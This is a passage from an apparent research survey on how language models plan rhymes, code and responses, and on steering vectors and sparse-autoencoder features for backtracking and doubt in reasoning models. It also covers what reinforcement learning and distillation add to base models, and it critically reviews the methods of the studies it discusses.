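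Differences between the tests probably explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the input and the steering switched on, so the model could reach the new rhyme whatever the second line contained. A second line that made the rhyme slightly easier might therefore have had no visible effect. The first line clearly had a strong influence, because when they turned the steering off, the model finished nearly 60 percent of the steered lines with the original rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering, so their test can detect much weaker preparation. Their criterion is also easier to meet, since a line only has to beat chance.

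The topic of the lines could explain part of this result. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, so a vector averaged over them may encode the topic as well as the sound. A second line about darkness would then tend to end in "night" or "light" even if the model hadn't planned the rhyme.

Both results would fit a model that prepares for the rhyme only in the last few words of the line. In Qwen-3, the rhyme features became active late in the line. In Gemma2 9B, the two heads attended to the end of the first line throughout, but usually affected the next token only towards the end of the second. In Haiku, by contrast, the "rabbit" features influenced the choice of "like" in the middle of the line.

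Maar and colleagues also steered answers to questions. They used pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart", and steered at or near the end of the question. In all 23 models, steering towards "heart" made "a" more common and "an" less common. Producing this shift requires much less than reliably choosing the right article, which the small Qwen-3 models couldn't do. The steering vector might also have carried information about the article itself, separately from the noun.

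A small follow-up on Gemma3 27B addresses this second problem. The question was how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and the answer began "Now there". Steering made the model write "is" 93 percent of the time and the wrong answer "1" 58 percent of the time. When the researchers instead added "is" to the prompt, the model never wrote "1". The steering vector must therefore have contained information about the number as well as the verb. However, this was their clearest example. Across the questions whose answer was 3, steering changed the number in only 9 percent of cases.

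### Planning in code

Poems and articles are narrow tests. Nainani and colleagues studied short Python programs written by Gemma-2-2B and required a planning feature to meet two criteria. First, the feature must promote a particular token that appears later in the program. Second, suppressing the feature at an earlier point must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output. They call it improvisation when a feature matters only just before its token appears.

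They applied the criteria to 60 problems that the instruction-tuned model had solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. In one case, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which in Python means sorting with a key that ends in "x[1]". A feature for the later "1" was already active while the model was predicting the comma before this key. When they suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

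Some of the labels are questionable. For a program that computes tetrahedral numbers, Nainani and colleagues trace the plan to write a "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the instructions. That word comes before the name of the problem, and the model can't attend to later tokens, so the activation there can't contain a plan for this formula. A feature can apparently meet both criteria because it supports a common token in a general way.

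The base model solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. They interpret this as two competing plans. As with "rabbit" and "habit", though, they found no step in which the model compared where each plan would lead.

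### Predicting a whole response from the prompt

The broadest claims about planning rest on probes alone. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small probes on a model's activations at the end of a prompt, before it had written anything. The probes predicted six properties of the coming response:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
- which animal a story would introduce
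- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer would be correct
- whether it would judge a statement accurately

All six predictions beat the baselines, and the probes still worked to some degree on data sets they hadn't seen. Within a family, probes predicted the tested properties better in larger models. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of their response as soon as they have read the prompt, but acknowledge that they haven't established whether these representations influence what the model writes.

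Hanna and Ameisen object to this claim, which they tested in the story experiment by swapping the activations at the end of the prompt. The model mostly kept its original animal. They tested only the animals, so the other five properties could turn out differently, but some of those have obvious explanations that involve no plan. For instance, a hard question makes a wrong answer more likely, so a probe that detects difficulty will predict errors. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes the general point that a signal about possible futures may reflect relations in the task, a computation of consequences, or something the decoder has learned to reconstruct.

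### Scale, architecture and the pressure to plan

Within the Qwen-3 family, planning improves with model size, and forward planning develops before backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn. A model needs a representation of the later word and a way to work back from it, which differs from task to task. For example, choosing "an" before "accountant" and building a line towards a rhyme use separate circuits. A model with limited capacity would learn such circuits one at a time, starting with those that reduce its training error most. Across families, size does not predict planning ability well, as the comparison of Gemma2 9B with Llama-3.1-70B shows.

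The way language models learn may also give them little reason to plan. In pretraining, the model predicts each token of an existing text with all the correct earlier tokens in view, a procedure called teacher forcing. For a prompt $p$ and a correct response $r_1, r_2, \ldots$, training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \log P_\theta(r_i \mid p, r_{<i})\right],$$

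where $r_{<i}$ stands for the correct tokens before $r_i$, and not for tokens that the model wrote itself.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a simple task in which this procedure fails. Several paths lead outward from a central point, and one of them ends at a goal. The model sees the start, the goal and a list of all the connections, and has to write out the right path. Only the first step requires looking ahead to see which path reaches the goal, because each point after that has one onward connection.

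During training, the model always has the correct first step when it predicts the second. It can therefore get every later step right by looking up the next connection in the list, without learning to find the goal. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that the first step then gets too little of the error signal that would teach the model to look ahead. When the trained model writes a path by itself, it can't reliably choose the first step, and it then follows whichever path it has started on. Training the model to predict several tokens at once, without giving it the correct earlier ones, solved the problem in some settings.

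Hanna and Ameisen apply the same reasoning to "an accountant". If the model wrongly favours "a", training penalises that one prediction and then supplies "an", so the mistake never affects the rest of the sentence. The penalty is small, but it still puts some pressure on the model to get "an" right, and the 14B model did learn to.

Changing the training objective may not be enough to make a model plan much more. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary next-token training with training on several future tokens, measuring how much information a model's activations share with those at later positions. Training on several tokens made the models only modestly less short-sighted. The task mattered more, since activations carried information about distant tokens mainly when the task required it.

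On-policy reinforcement learning might have a stronger effect. Here the model writes its own response and is rewarded for the result, so it has to continue from its own mistakes, and a poor early choice can leave it with no reward. Hanna and Ameisen propose that models trained this way may face more pressure to plan, which would make reasoning models such as R1 more likely to plan than the models in these experiments.

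They didn't test this. Comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models are only loosely relevant, because instruction tuning changes many things at once, and their results are mixed. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on their measures of rhyme planning. In Qwen-3, the base models were slightly better at choosing "an", while the instruction-tuned models were much better at choosing "is". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this difference to the training data, because the second task involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises.

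## Steering a reasoning model to backtrack or express doubt

Venhoff and colleagues studied backtracking and doubt in reasoning models. They found that adding one vector to the residual stream made a model backtrack more, and subtracting it made the model backtrack less. It is much less clear what such a vector represents.

### Building a vector for each behaviour

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks in ten categories, including mathematical logic, spatial reasoning and lateral thinking. Three distilled versions of R1, with 1.5B, 8B and 14B parameters, answered them in up to 1,000 tokens each, and GPT-4o split the responses into labelled passages. One task was a riddle asking what has cities without houses, forests without trees and rivers without water (a map). In R1's response, GPT-4o labelled "Maybe it's a city without residential buildings" as example testing, "That might be a stretch,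 though" as uncertainty, and "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities" as backtracking.

The researchers had counted the sentences that showed each behaviour, and four behaviours distinguished reasoning models from ordinary ones: backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing with examples and adding knowledge. They built a vector for each of the four.

For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the activations over the labelled passages. They included the token just before each passage, where the model may already be switching to the new behaviour. Subtracting the average over the full set of responses gave a candidate vector $u^c_\ell$ for behaviour $c$ at each layer $\ell$. They then rescaled it:

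$$u^{c,\mathrm{norm}}_\ell = u^c_\ell \cdot \frac{\lVert \bar{a}_\ell \rVert}{\lVert u^c_\ell \rVert},$$

where $\bar{a}_\ell$ is the mean activation over all tokens at that layer. This keeps the vector's direction and sets its length to that of the mean activation. Without this step, one behaviour might seem easier to steer than another only because its vector was longer.

### Choosing a layer with attribution patching

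Testing every vector at every layer by activation patching would take a separate run each time. Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate:

$$\Delta L \approx (u^c_\ell)^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_\ell}$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the activation just before a labelled passage, and $L$ measures the change in the model's next-token prediction. The gradient $\partial L / \partial a_\ell$ measures how sensitive $L$ is to a small change in each component of the activation. Multiplying each component of the vector by its sensitivity and summing the products predicts the effect of adding the whole vector. One backward pass gives the gradients for all layers.

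The estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the vector's length, which is doubtful for a vector as long as the mean activation. It also counts any change in the prediction, whether or not the new token would start a backtracking passage. A high score therefore shows that the model is sensitive to the vector at that layer, but steering is needed to find out what the vector does.

The scores peaked in the middle layers. For backtracking, the researchers chose layer 17 in the 1.5B model, layer 12 in the 8B model and layer 29 in the 14B model. They avoided early layers where the vectors closely resembled the embeddings of particular tokens, since steering there might only insert a word.

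### What steering changed

On 50 new tasks, adding the vector for backtracking, uncertainty or example testing increased the share of text that showed that behaviour, and subtracting it reduced the share. Most of the vectors pointed in clearly different directions, but those for backtracking and uncertainty were moderately similar.

A full example from the 14B model uses the vector for adding knowledge. The model had to find the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. Without steering, it recalled the size of the deck and the formula for combinations, then calculated the number of possible hands step by step. With the vector added, it also listed the four suits, named the hypergeometric distribution and defined each term in its formula. With the vector subtracted, it went straight to a short calculation and wrote that the deck has 27 cards that aren't hearts, instead of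 39. One example can't show that the subtraction caused the mistake, but the model had skipped working out that number.

### From steering to mechanism

These results show that the vectors can change the behaviour. To conclude that the model normally uses this direction to backtrack, we would also need evidence that the labels correspond to a real internal state, that other vectors don't have the same effect, and that the vector changes little else.

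Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o, which labelled the behaviours, sometimes missed them or marked ones that weren't there. They also used its labels to measure the results, so a consistent error, such as treating every "Wait" as backtracking, could affect both the vector and its apparent success.

Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested labels for reflection based on keywords such as "wait" and "verify". They took 541 points where the 1.5B distill had begun a reflective paragraph, and had the model continue from each point ten more times. The model reflected in none of the continuations at 54 percent of the points, and in at least eight of the ten at only 36 points. Most of the labels therefore marked places where the model had happened to reflect, rather than places where it would reflect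 consistently. A steering vector built from the 36 stable points worked better than one built from all 541, while vectors built from random sets of 36 points did no better than the one from the full set.

This instability may not be general. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) resampled Qwen3-1.7B from paragraph breaks just before a "Wait", and the model expressed doubt again 96.5 percent of the time. The two studies used different models and different rules for what counts as doubt.

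Vitenko's experiment also tests whether the direction matters. It uses a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to change a planned "rabbit" to "mouse". At a paragraph break, the autoencoder converts the activation into a written description that includes a prediction of what comes next. Vitenko wrote two versions of this description, one predicting doubt and the other predicting that the model would carry on. He converted both back into activations and moved the model's activation a small step along the difference between them. The table gives the share of continuations whose next paragraph began with doubt.

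| Added at the paragraph break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a "Wait" paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit towards doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit towards carrying on | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

With weak steering, the edits had effects that the random vector didn't, so the result depends on the direction. This didn't hold at higher strengths, where even the control edits suppressed doubt.

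Venhoff and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors, and an example from another task shows why one is useful. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested steering on models that had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A vector computed from randomly shuffled labels appeared to correct 100 percent of the errors, because it reversed every prediction of one type. In an R1 distill, a large gain in accuracy turned out to come from better-formatted answers.

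A steering vector can also affect more than its intended behaviour. In *Reflection Steering*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared a difference-of-means vector for reflection with the average activation during reasoning, their rough stand-in for reasoning in general. The reflection vector overlapped with this average about 70 times as much as a random direction did. When they weakened reflection in Qwen3-30B-A3B without first removing the overlap, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, fell from 70.7 to 67.2 percent, a difference of only about seven questions. When they removed the overlap first, accuracy didn't change and the model still used 20.9 percent fewer tokens.

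The effect of steering also depended on the method. Hu and colleagues normally scaled down the reflection direction already present in the activation. When they instead applied a fixed shift meant to suppress reflection, responses became 27.8 percent longer. Because steering with the same direction can lengthen or shorten the reasoning, it is risky to infer the direction's normal role from one steering method.

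Other directions also influence backtracking. Confidence vectors sharply reduced it in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), and they changed the probability of words such as "Wait" in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026). A vector that controls backtracking need not be the only one that does.

### Features found without labelled sentences

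Researchers can use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for reasoning features without labelling sentences first. An SAE is similar to the transcoder used on Haiku, but it reconstructs the same activation it reads, as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of the 8B distill.

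To find the features involved in reasoning, they first chose ten words that R1 uses much more often than ordinary written solutions do. They then scored each feature $i$:

$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu(i, D_R)}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_R)}\, H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu(i, D_{\neg R})}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_{\neg R})}$$

$D_R$ contains the activations from two tokens before each of these words to three tokens after it, and $D_{\neg R}$ contains all the others. $\mu$ is the feature's average activation, which the formula divides by the total for all features. $H_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the feature responds equally to all ten words, and $\alpha$ sets how much $H_i$ affects the score. A feature therefore scores high if it is active around many of the words and mostly inactive elsewhere. The researchers inspected the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to represent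 uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

This method needs no labelled sentences, but it still needs a list of words. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) avoids such a list by training SAEs with only 5 to 50 features on whole sentences. With so few features, each has to cover a broad type of reasoning step. The paper also examines how much of this behaviour the base model already has.

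Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features associated with reasoning respond to reasoning itself or just to its vocabulary. From several SAEs, including the one by Galichin and colleagues, they selected the features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few words or short phrases associated with each feature into the ordinary text. This activated 45 to 90 percent of the features, depending on the model, layer and data. For 248 of the remaining features, they had Gemini 3 Pro write ordinary passages that would activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that would not activate it. None of the 248 met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

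The first test is arguably too strict. The word "Wait" is good evidence that the writer has begun to doubt something, so a feature that tracks doubt might well respond to the word even in an odd place. The paraphrase results are stronger evidence against a feature tracking doubt, because such a feature should stay active when the doubt is expressed in other words. Still, Ma and colleagues selected features by their own measure and didn't specifically test the 46 verified ones. They also note that reasoning might be spread over many features, none of which would pass the tests alone.

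### The word "wait" and the act of going back

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) examined the activation just before the 8B distill writes "wait". They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, to find features jointly in the distill and its base model. They then used a form of attribution patching to estimate how much each of 32,768 features contributed to the probability of "wait", and kept the 50 that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most.

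The researchers steered with each feature on one problem, finding three primes that add up to 100. Many of the features that promoted "wait" soon made the model output "WaitWait..." and nothing useful. The researchers' best guess is that these features simply help produce the word. The features that suppressed "wait" had more varied effects. One sent the model back to its initial approach, another made it repeat that it didn't know, and others led it to recall irrelevant facts or wrap up. A feature's effect on the next "wait" does not reliably predict whether it makes the model reconsider.

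Other evidence suggests that the vectors do more than promote one word. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) built its main steering vectors around "Wait", then repeated the work with "Hmm" and got closely matching results. The effect is therefore not limited to "Wait", although a vector could still promote a whole group of such words. In Vitenko's study, a direction built from the edited descriptions and a difference-of-means direction each removed about 90 percent of the paragraphs that opened with doubt. The first shortened the model's typical reasoning by 55 percent and the second by only 27 percent, so their effects must have differed in some other way. When Vitenko banned the doubt words altogether, the model in one example checked its work in Chinese.

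### Whether more backtracking corrects more errors

Much of the checking that models write does not change the answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that reflection after a first candidate answer mostly confirms it. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers when it checked them, and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Vitenko interrupted Qwen3-1.7B before paragraphs where it expressed doubt and made it answer immediately. The model was already right 42.6 percent of the time, and in 97 percent of those cases the check left the answer unchanged.

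Suppressing reflection can shorten responses with little loss of accuracy. *ReflCtrl* (2025) reports using up to 43.2 percent fewer tokens while preserving accuracy. Zhuang and colleagues raised accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, from 60.8 to 78.4 percent. But they capped responses at 4,096 tokens, so part of the gain may have come from more responses finishing within the limit.

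Harder problems seem to need more checking. When Vitenko steered Qwen3-1.7B away from doubt, its accuracy on MATH-500 didn't change at the easiest level and fell by 8.2 percentage points at the hardest. Some of that loss could be general damage from steering. But a separate test without steering also suggests late checks matter. Vitenko let the model reason until it gave the same answer at four paragraph breaks in a row. Accepting that answer lowered accuracy by 13.7 points compared with letting the model continue.

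Attempts to improve accuracy by adding reflection have had mixed results. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) found that steering towards reflection worked less well than instructing the model to reflect. Troitskii and colleagues steered four features at the start of responses to 100 mathematics problems. All four lengthened the responses, by 21 to 45 percent, but three left accuracy near its original 81 percent and the fourth lowered it to 61 percent.

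Galichin and colleagues had more success. Amplifying one feature for uncertainty raised the 8B distill's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 53.3 to 66.7 percent, or from 16 to 20 of the 30 problems. The responses also became slightly shorter, so longer reasoning can't explain the gain. However, the researchers had picked this feature as one of the best performers in an earlier test of all 46 features, which makes a lucky result more likely.

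The benefit of reconsidering may depend on when the model does it. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, analysed more than a million chains of thought and found that changes of strategy were rare and seldom improved accuracy. But triggering a change when the model was very uncertain reliably improved accuracy. Vitenko could predict fairly well from the activations whether a coming check would turn a wrong answer into a right one. Two attempts to use such differences to remove only the useless checks balanced accuracy and length no better than steering at every paragraph break.

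## What reasoning training adds to the base model

Base models rarely backtrack, while the reasoning models made from them do so often. Training could have built a new mechanism for this, or it could have taught the model to use one it already had. Which of these happened may depend on the type of training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own successful solutions, so it mostly reinforces steps that the model already takes sometimes. Distillation, a form of supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on text from a stronger reasoning model, which may contain steps that the weaker model would never have taken itself.

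### A backtracking direction in the base model

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with the distilled model that DeepSeek made from it. Like Venhoff and colleagues, Ward and Lin's team built difference-of-means vectors for backtracking, but they used activations from before the backtracking began. They also took activations from both the base model and the distilled one.

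The distill wrote solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where it backtracked. The researchers then ran this text through both the distill and the base model. The most effective vectors came from around layer 10 of 32, 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking. This window usually covers the start of the previous sentence. The model has not yet written "Wait" at that point, so the activations are more likely to reflect whatever leads to the backtracking than the word itself.

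Ward and colleagues added each vector to each model during generation and counted how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm". The base model's vector made the distill backtrack about as much as the distill's own vector did, but neither vector made the base model backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would normally be close to 0.

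The researchers conclude that the base model already had this representation and that training repurposed it, so that only the distill uses it to start backtracking. However, the base model's vector came from text that the distill had written. This shows that the base model represents something about passages that lead up to backtracking, perhaps a doubtful step, but not that the representation is active when the base model writes its own solutions. Some similarity between the two models' vectors is also expected, because the distill started from the base model's weights.

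To check whether the vector simply promoted certain words, Ward and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how strongly it promoted "wait" and "but". The base model's layer-10 vector didn't promote these words. Vectors from later layers did, but they were less effective for steering. This rules out a direct path from the layer-10 vector to these words. However, later layers could still convert the vector into "Wait" without the model reconsidering anything, and the logit lens is often unreliable this early in a network.

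The researchers also compared the vector with five other changes to the activations:

- adding the average activation
- adding random noise
- scaling up the existing activation
- adding a vector for deduction
- adding a vector for setting up the problem

The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than any of these. Random noise also made the distill write "Wait" more often, and its text stayed coherent. Ward and colleagues don't explain why. The noise might disrupt the reasoning in a way that the model treats like an error, or it might make the model less certain of the next word, which would make "Wait" more likely. In Vitenko's experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, however, a random vector didn't increase doubt.

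Counting words also exaggerates the effect of strong steering. Without steering, GPT-4o judged that the distilled model was backtracking in 63 percent of the sentences flagged by the word count. At the highest steering strength in this comparison, that fell to 48 percent. The researchers read flagged sentences themselves and judged about 83 percent to be genuine backtracking.

### Why the direction fails as a detector

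Activity along this direction does not reliably predict when the distill is about to backtrack, which suggests that the model does not rely on the direction alone. Ward and colleagues found that the model sometimes backtracked without the direction being active shortly before, and that the direction was sometimes active when no backtracking followed. In one solution, about an ant walking along the edges of a cube, it was active at tokens throughout the text.

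They infer that it is one of several signals that the model combines. As an illustration, suppose the model backtracks when a weighted sum of signals $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ passes a threshold $\theta$:

$$w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \cdots + w_n s_n > \theta$$

Steering can raise $s_1$ so far that the sum passes the threshold whatever the other signals are. In normal use, $s_1$ varies much less, and it predicts the sum poorly. This would explain why the direction works for steering but not for detection, and why moderate steering worked when weak steering didn't. But the researchers haven't identified the other signals, and they present the result as an existence proof from a single model.

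### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Ward's experiment concerns one direction and one behaviour. The July 2026 version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, which shares two authors with Ward's paper, is broader. The researchers try to reproduce a reasoning model's performance by steering its base model, a method they call constructive model diffing. They use vectors that each make the base model carry out a type of reasoning step, and use the reasoning model to determine when to apply each one. They argue that if this hybrid performs well, the base model could already carry out the steps and learned from reasoning training when to use them.

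To find the types of step, they trained their small sentence-level autoencoders on each reasoning model's answers to 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. At most three features could be active per sentence. They settled on 5 to 15 features for each model, and OpenAI's o4-mini named the features from example sentences. The names include "Algebraic Manipulation Steps", "Problem Decomposition" and "Answer Declarations". When they retrained one autoencoder from different random starting points, about 93 percent of the features matched between runs.

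Next, they trained a "category vector" in the base model for each feature. They ran the reasoning model's solutions through the base model and found the tokens that the base model would not have chosen. At each such position $p$, they used the reasoning model's activation to identify the most active feature, $c$. They then changed the base model's activation $h_p$, about 37 percent of the way through the network:

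$$h_p \leftarrow h_p + \alpha(h_p, c)\, V_c$$

$V_c$ is the vector for that category, and $\alpha$ is a strength that a small network calculates from the base model's activation. Training adjusted both so that the base model was more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token.

The hybrid runs both models on the text so far. If they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the autoencoder picks a category from the reasoning model's activation, the corresponding vector steers the base model, and the base model chooses the token. The reasoning model never supplies a token that the base model did not choose. The researchers measure success as the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

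$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{hybrid}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{reasoning}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

The tests covered nine pairs of models on three sets of mathematics problems. Four of the reasoning models came from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) series, trained by reinforcement learning directly from base models. Four were R1 distills, and the ninth, QwQ-32B, had supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. The table averages the results over the three sets.

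| Reasoning model | Training | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 95% | 6% |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 81% | 6% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 62% | 6% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 68% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | −2% | 13% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | −3% | 15% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 19% | 14% |
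| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 20% | 23% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 20% | 24% |

The average recovery was about 76 percent for the models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper gives an average of 11 percent for the distilled models, but that figure includes QwQ. The four distilled models alone average 8.5 percent.

The percentages refer to gaps of different sizes. On MATH-500, ORZ-0.5B scores only 9 points above its base model, while the 8B distill scores 62 points above its own. The 32B models allow a fairer comparison because they share a base model and have similar gaps. Steering with the ORZ-32B vectors raised the base model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 61 to 82 percent, compared with 96 percent for ORZ-32B itself. Steering with the 32B distill's vectors raised it to only 66 percent, compared with 98 percent for the distill itself.

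The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds or changes mechanisms. In the October 2025 version of the paper, they had claimed that thinking models in general mainly learn when to use existing mechanisms, without distinguishing between the two kinds of training.

They also removed parts of the method for ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, where the full hybrid recovered about 77 percent of the gap on two of the problem sets. Choosing categories at random reduced this to between 20 and 28 percent. Replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions also made the smaller hybrid worse than its base model, but the larger one still recovered 28 percent of the gap. The vectors, the choice of category and the choice of position therefore all contribute.

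### How much of the skill comes from the guidance

The hybrid can't solve a problem without the reasoning model, which has to process every token. Wherever the models disagree, the base model gets help from a model that may already be heading toward the right answer. The researchers reply that a few vectors, applied to a small share of tokens, cannot carry enough information to dictate the answer. But thirty interventions, each chosen from ten categories, could in principle carry about 100 bits, far more than a numerical answer requires. This is only an upper limit, since the vectors were not trained to encode answers, but sparse steering doesn't rule out substantial help.

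Even an uncategorized disagreement is informative, because it shows that the reasoning model would not choose the base model's top token. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, found that where reinforcement learning had clearly changed the predictions of Qwen2.5-32B, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80 percent of the time. Steering the base model away from its first choice could therefore often be enough. The direction of steering still matters, since random directions did harm.

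Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, tested stronger guidance. The reasoning model writes the token wherever the two models' predictions differ most, and the base model then continues. They tested this on pairs including Llama-3.1-8B and its R1 distill, for which the hybrid had recovered nothing. When the distill wrote about 20 percent of the tokens, the base model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 4.6 to 55.4 percent, compared with 64.8 percent for the distill. The guidance closed 91 percent of the gap between the two models in Pass@8, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in eight attempts.

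The base model could therefore continue the distilled model's reasoning for long stretches, but it needed tokens that the category vectors had failed to produce. This fits the view that distillation teaches new content, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a few vectors are too crude to reproduce what distillation changed.

Another experiment by Shen and colleagues shows why high recovery doesn't prove that the skill was in the base model. They had an 8B reasoning model write about 13 percent of the tokens for Qwen3-0.6B-Base. Average accuracy rose from 13.0 to 52.4 percent, above the 43.4 percent of the 0.6B model's own reasoning version. By their measure, this recovered 157 percent of the gap. Some of that skill must have come from the larger model. The hybrid's guide is always the same size as its base model, so it can't add a larger network's abilities, but it could still add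 what it learned in training.

Shen and colleagues also tried using the base model's own uncertainty to decide when to intervene. The 8B model wrote about 8 percent of the tokens, and accuracy reached 65.8 percent. The base model's activity already contained a good signal of when it needed help, but the model lacked the right token to write at those points. This makes it hard to describe the base model as knowing how to reason but not when.

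The size of the gap between the base and reasoning models also depends on the prompts. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* gave the base model and the hybrid only the question, in a plain question-and-answer format, but also told the reasoning models to reason step by step. The comparison between the hybrid and the base model is fair because both received the same prompt, but a better prompt alone might have closed part of the gap that the hybrid closes.

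### Reinforcement learning without a guide

Experiments that need no reasoning model at run time give better evidence that the skills were already in the base model. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train only steering vectors, which they added at every token. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) had earlier found that such vectors could match full reinforcement learning on standard mathematics benchmarks.

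In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap to full training, largely by making the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt gave about three quarters of the same improvement. The last-layer vector had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, got similar results without further training. They looked for openings that a base model was already likely to write, and chose the one after which its repeated answers agreed most often. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, this was a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". Starting its answers with that opening raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for the version trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also raised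 the probability of the opening from 0.14 to 0.65.

These results support the claim that the base model can already reason, but they suggest that "learning when" is too elaborate an explanation for some models. Neither a constant vector nor an opening word contains a schedule for moving between calculation, planning and checking. Once the base model is in the right mode, it seems to organise many of the later steps itself. The timing of the cue still matters. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised Olmo's accuracy from 38 percent to about 70 percent, but inserting it later lowered accuracy below 38 percent.

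An opening word explains only part of what reinforcement learning changes. In *Sparse but Critical*, the more strongly trained of two versions of Qwen2.5-32B scored about 45 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 8 percent for the base model. Recovering that improvement with the base model required taking 7.8 percent of the tokens, about 280 per response, from the trained model.

Reinforcement learning may also create new combinations of skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 512 attempts per problem. If reinforcement learning only made existing solutions more likely, the earlier model should match the later one given enough attempts. It did when supervised training had already covered the combined task, but not when that training had taught only the component skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement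 learning could extend combinations to longer problems, but only if the model had already seen short ones. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning produced no new solutions. The papers probably disagree because their models' earlier training contained different material.

### Distillation and the origin of self-checking

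The evidence that distillation teaches new mechanisms is weaker than the evidence that reinforcement learning reuses old ones, because the claim about distillation rests mainly on the hybrid's failure. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* acknowledges that better vectors might recover more. The paper also cites the higher training loss of the distilled models' vectors as independent support, but the hybrid uses those same vectors, so poor training would produce both the higher loss and the hybrid's failure.

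Distillation does change more of the model's behaviour. *Sparse but Critical* found that supervised fine-tuning altered predictions at many more positions than reinforcement learning did in the same base model. Some of these changes may be stylistic, and would be hard to reproduce with a handful of vectors even if the underlying reasoning were the same. Ward's result also shows that distillation can reuse an existing representation. In that pair of models, distillation seems to have added the connection from the representation to backtracking.

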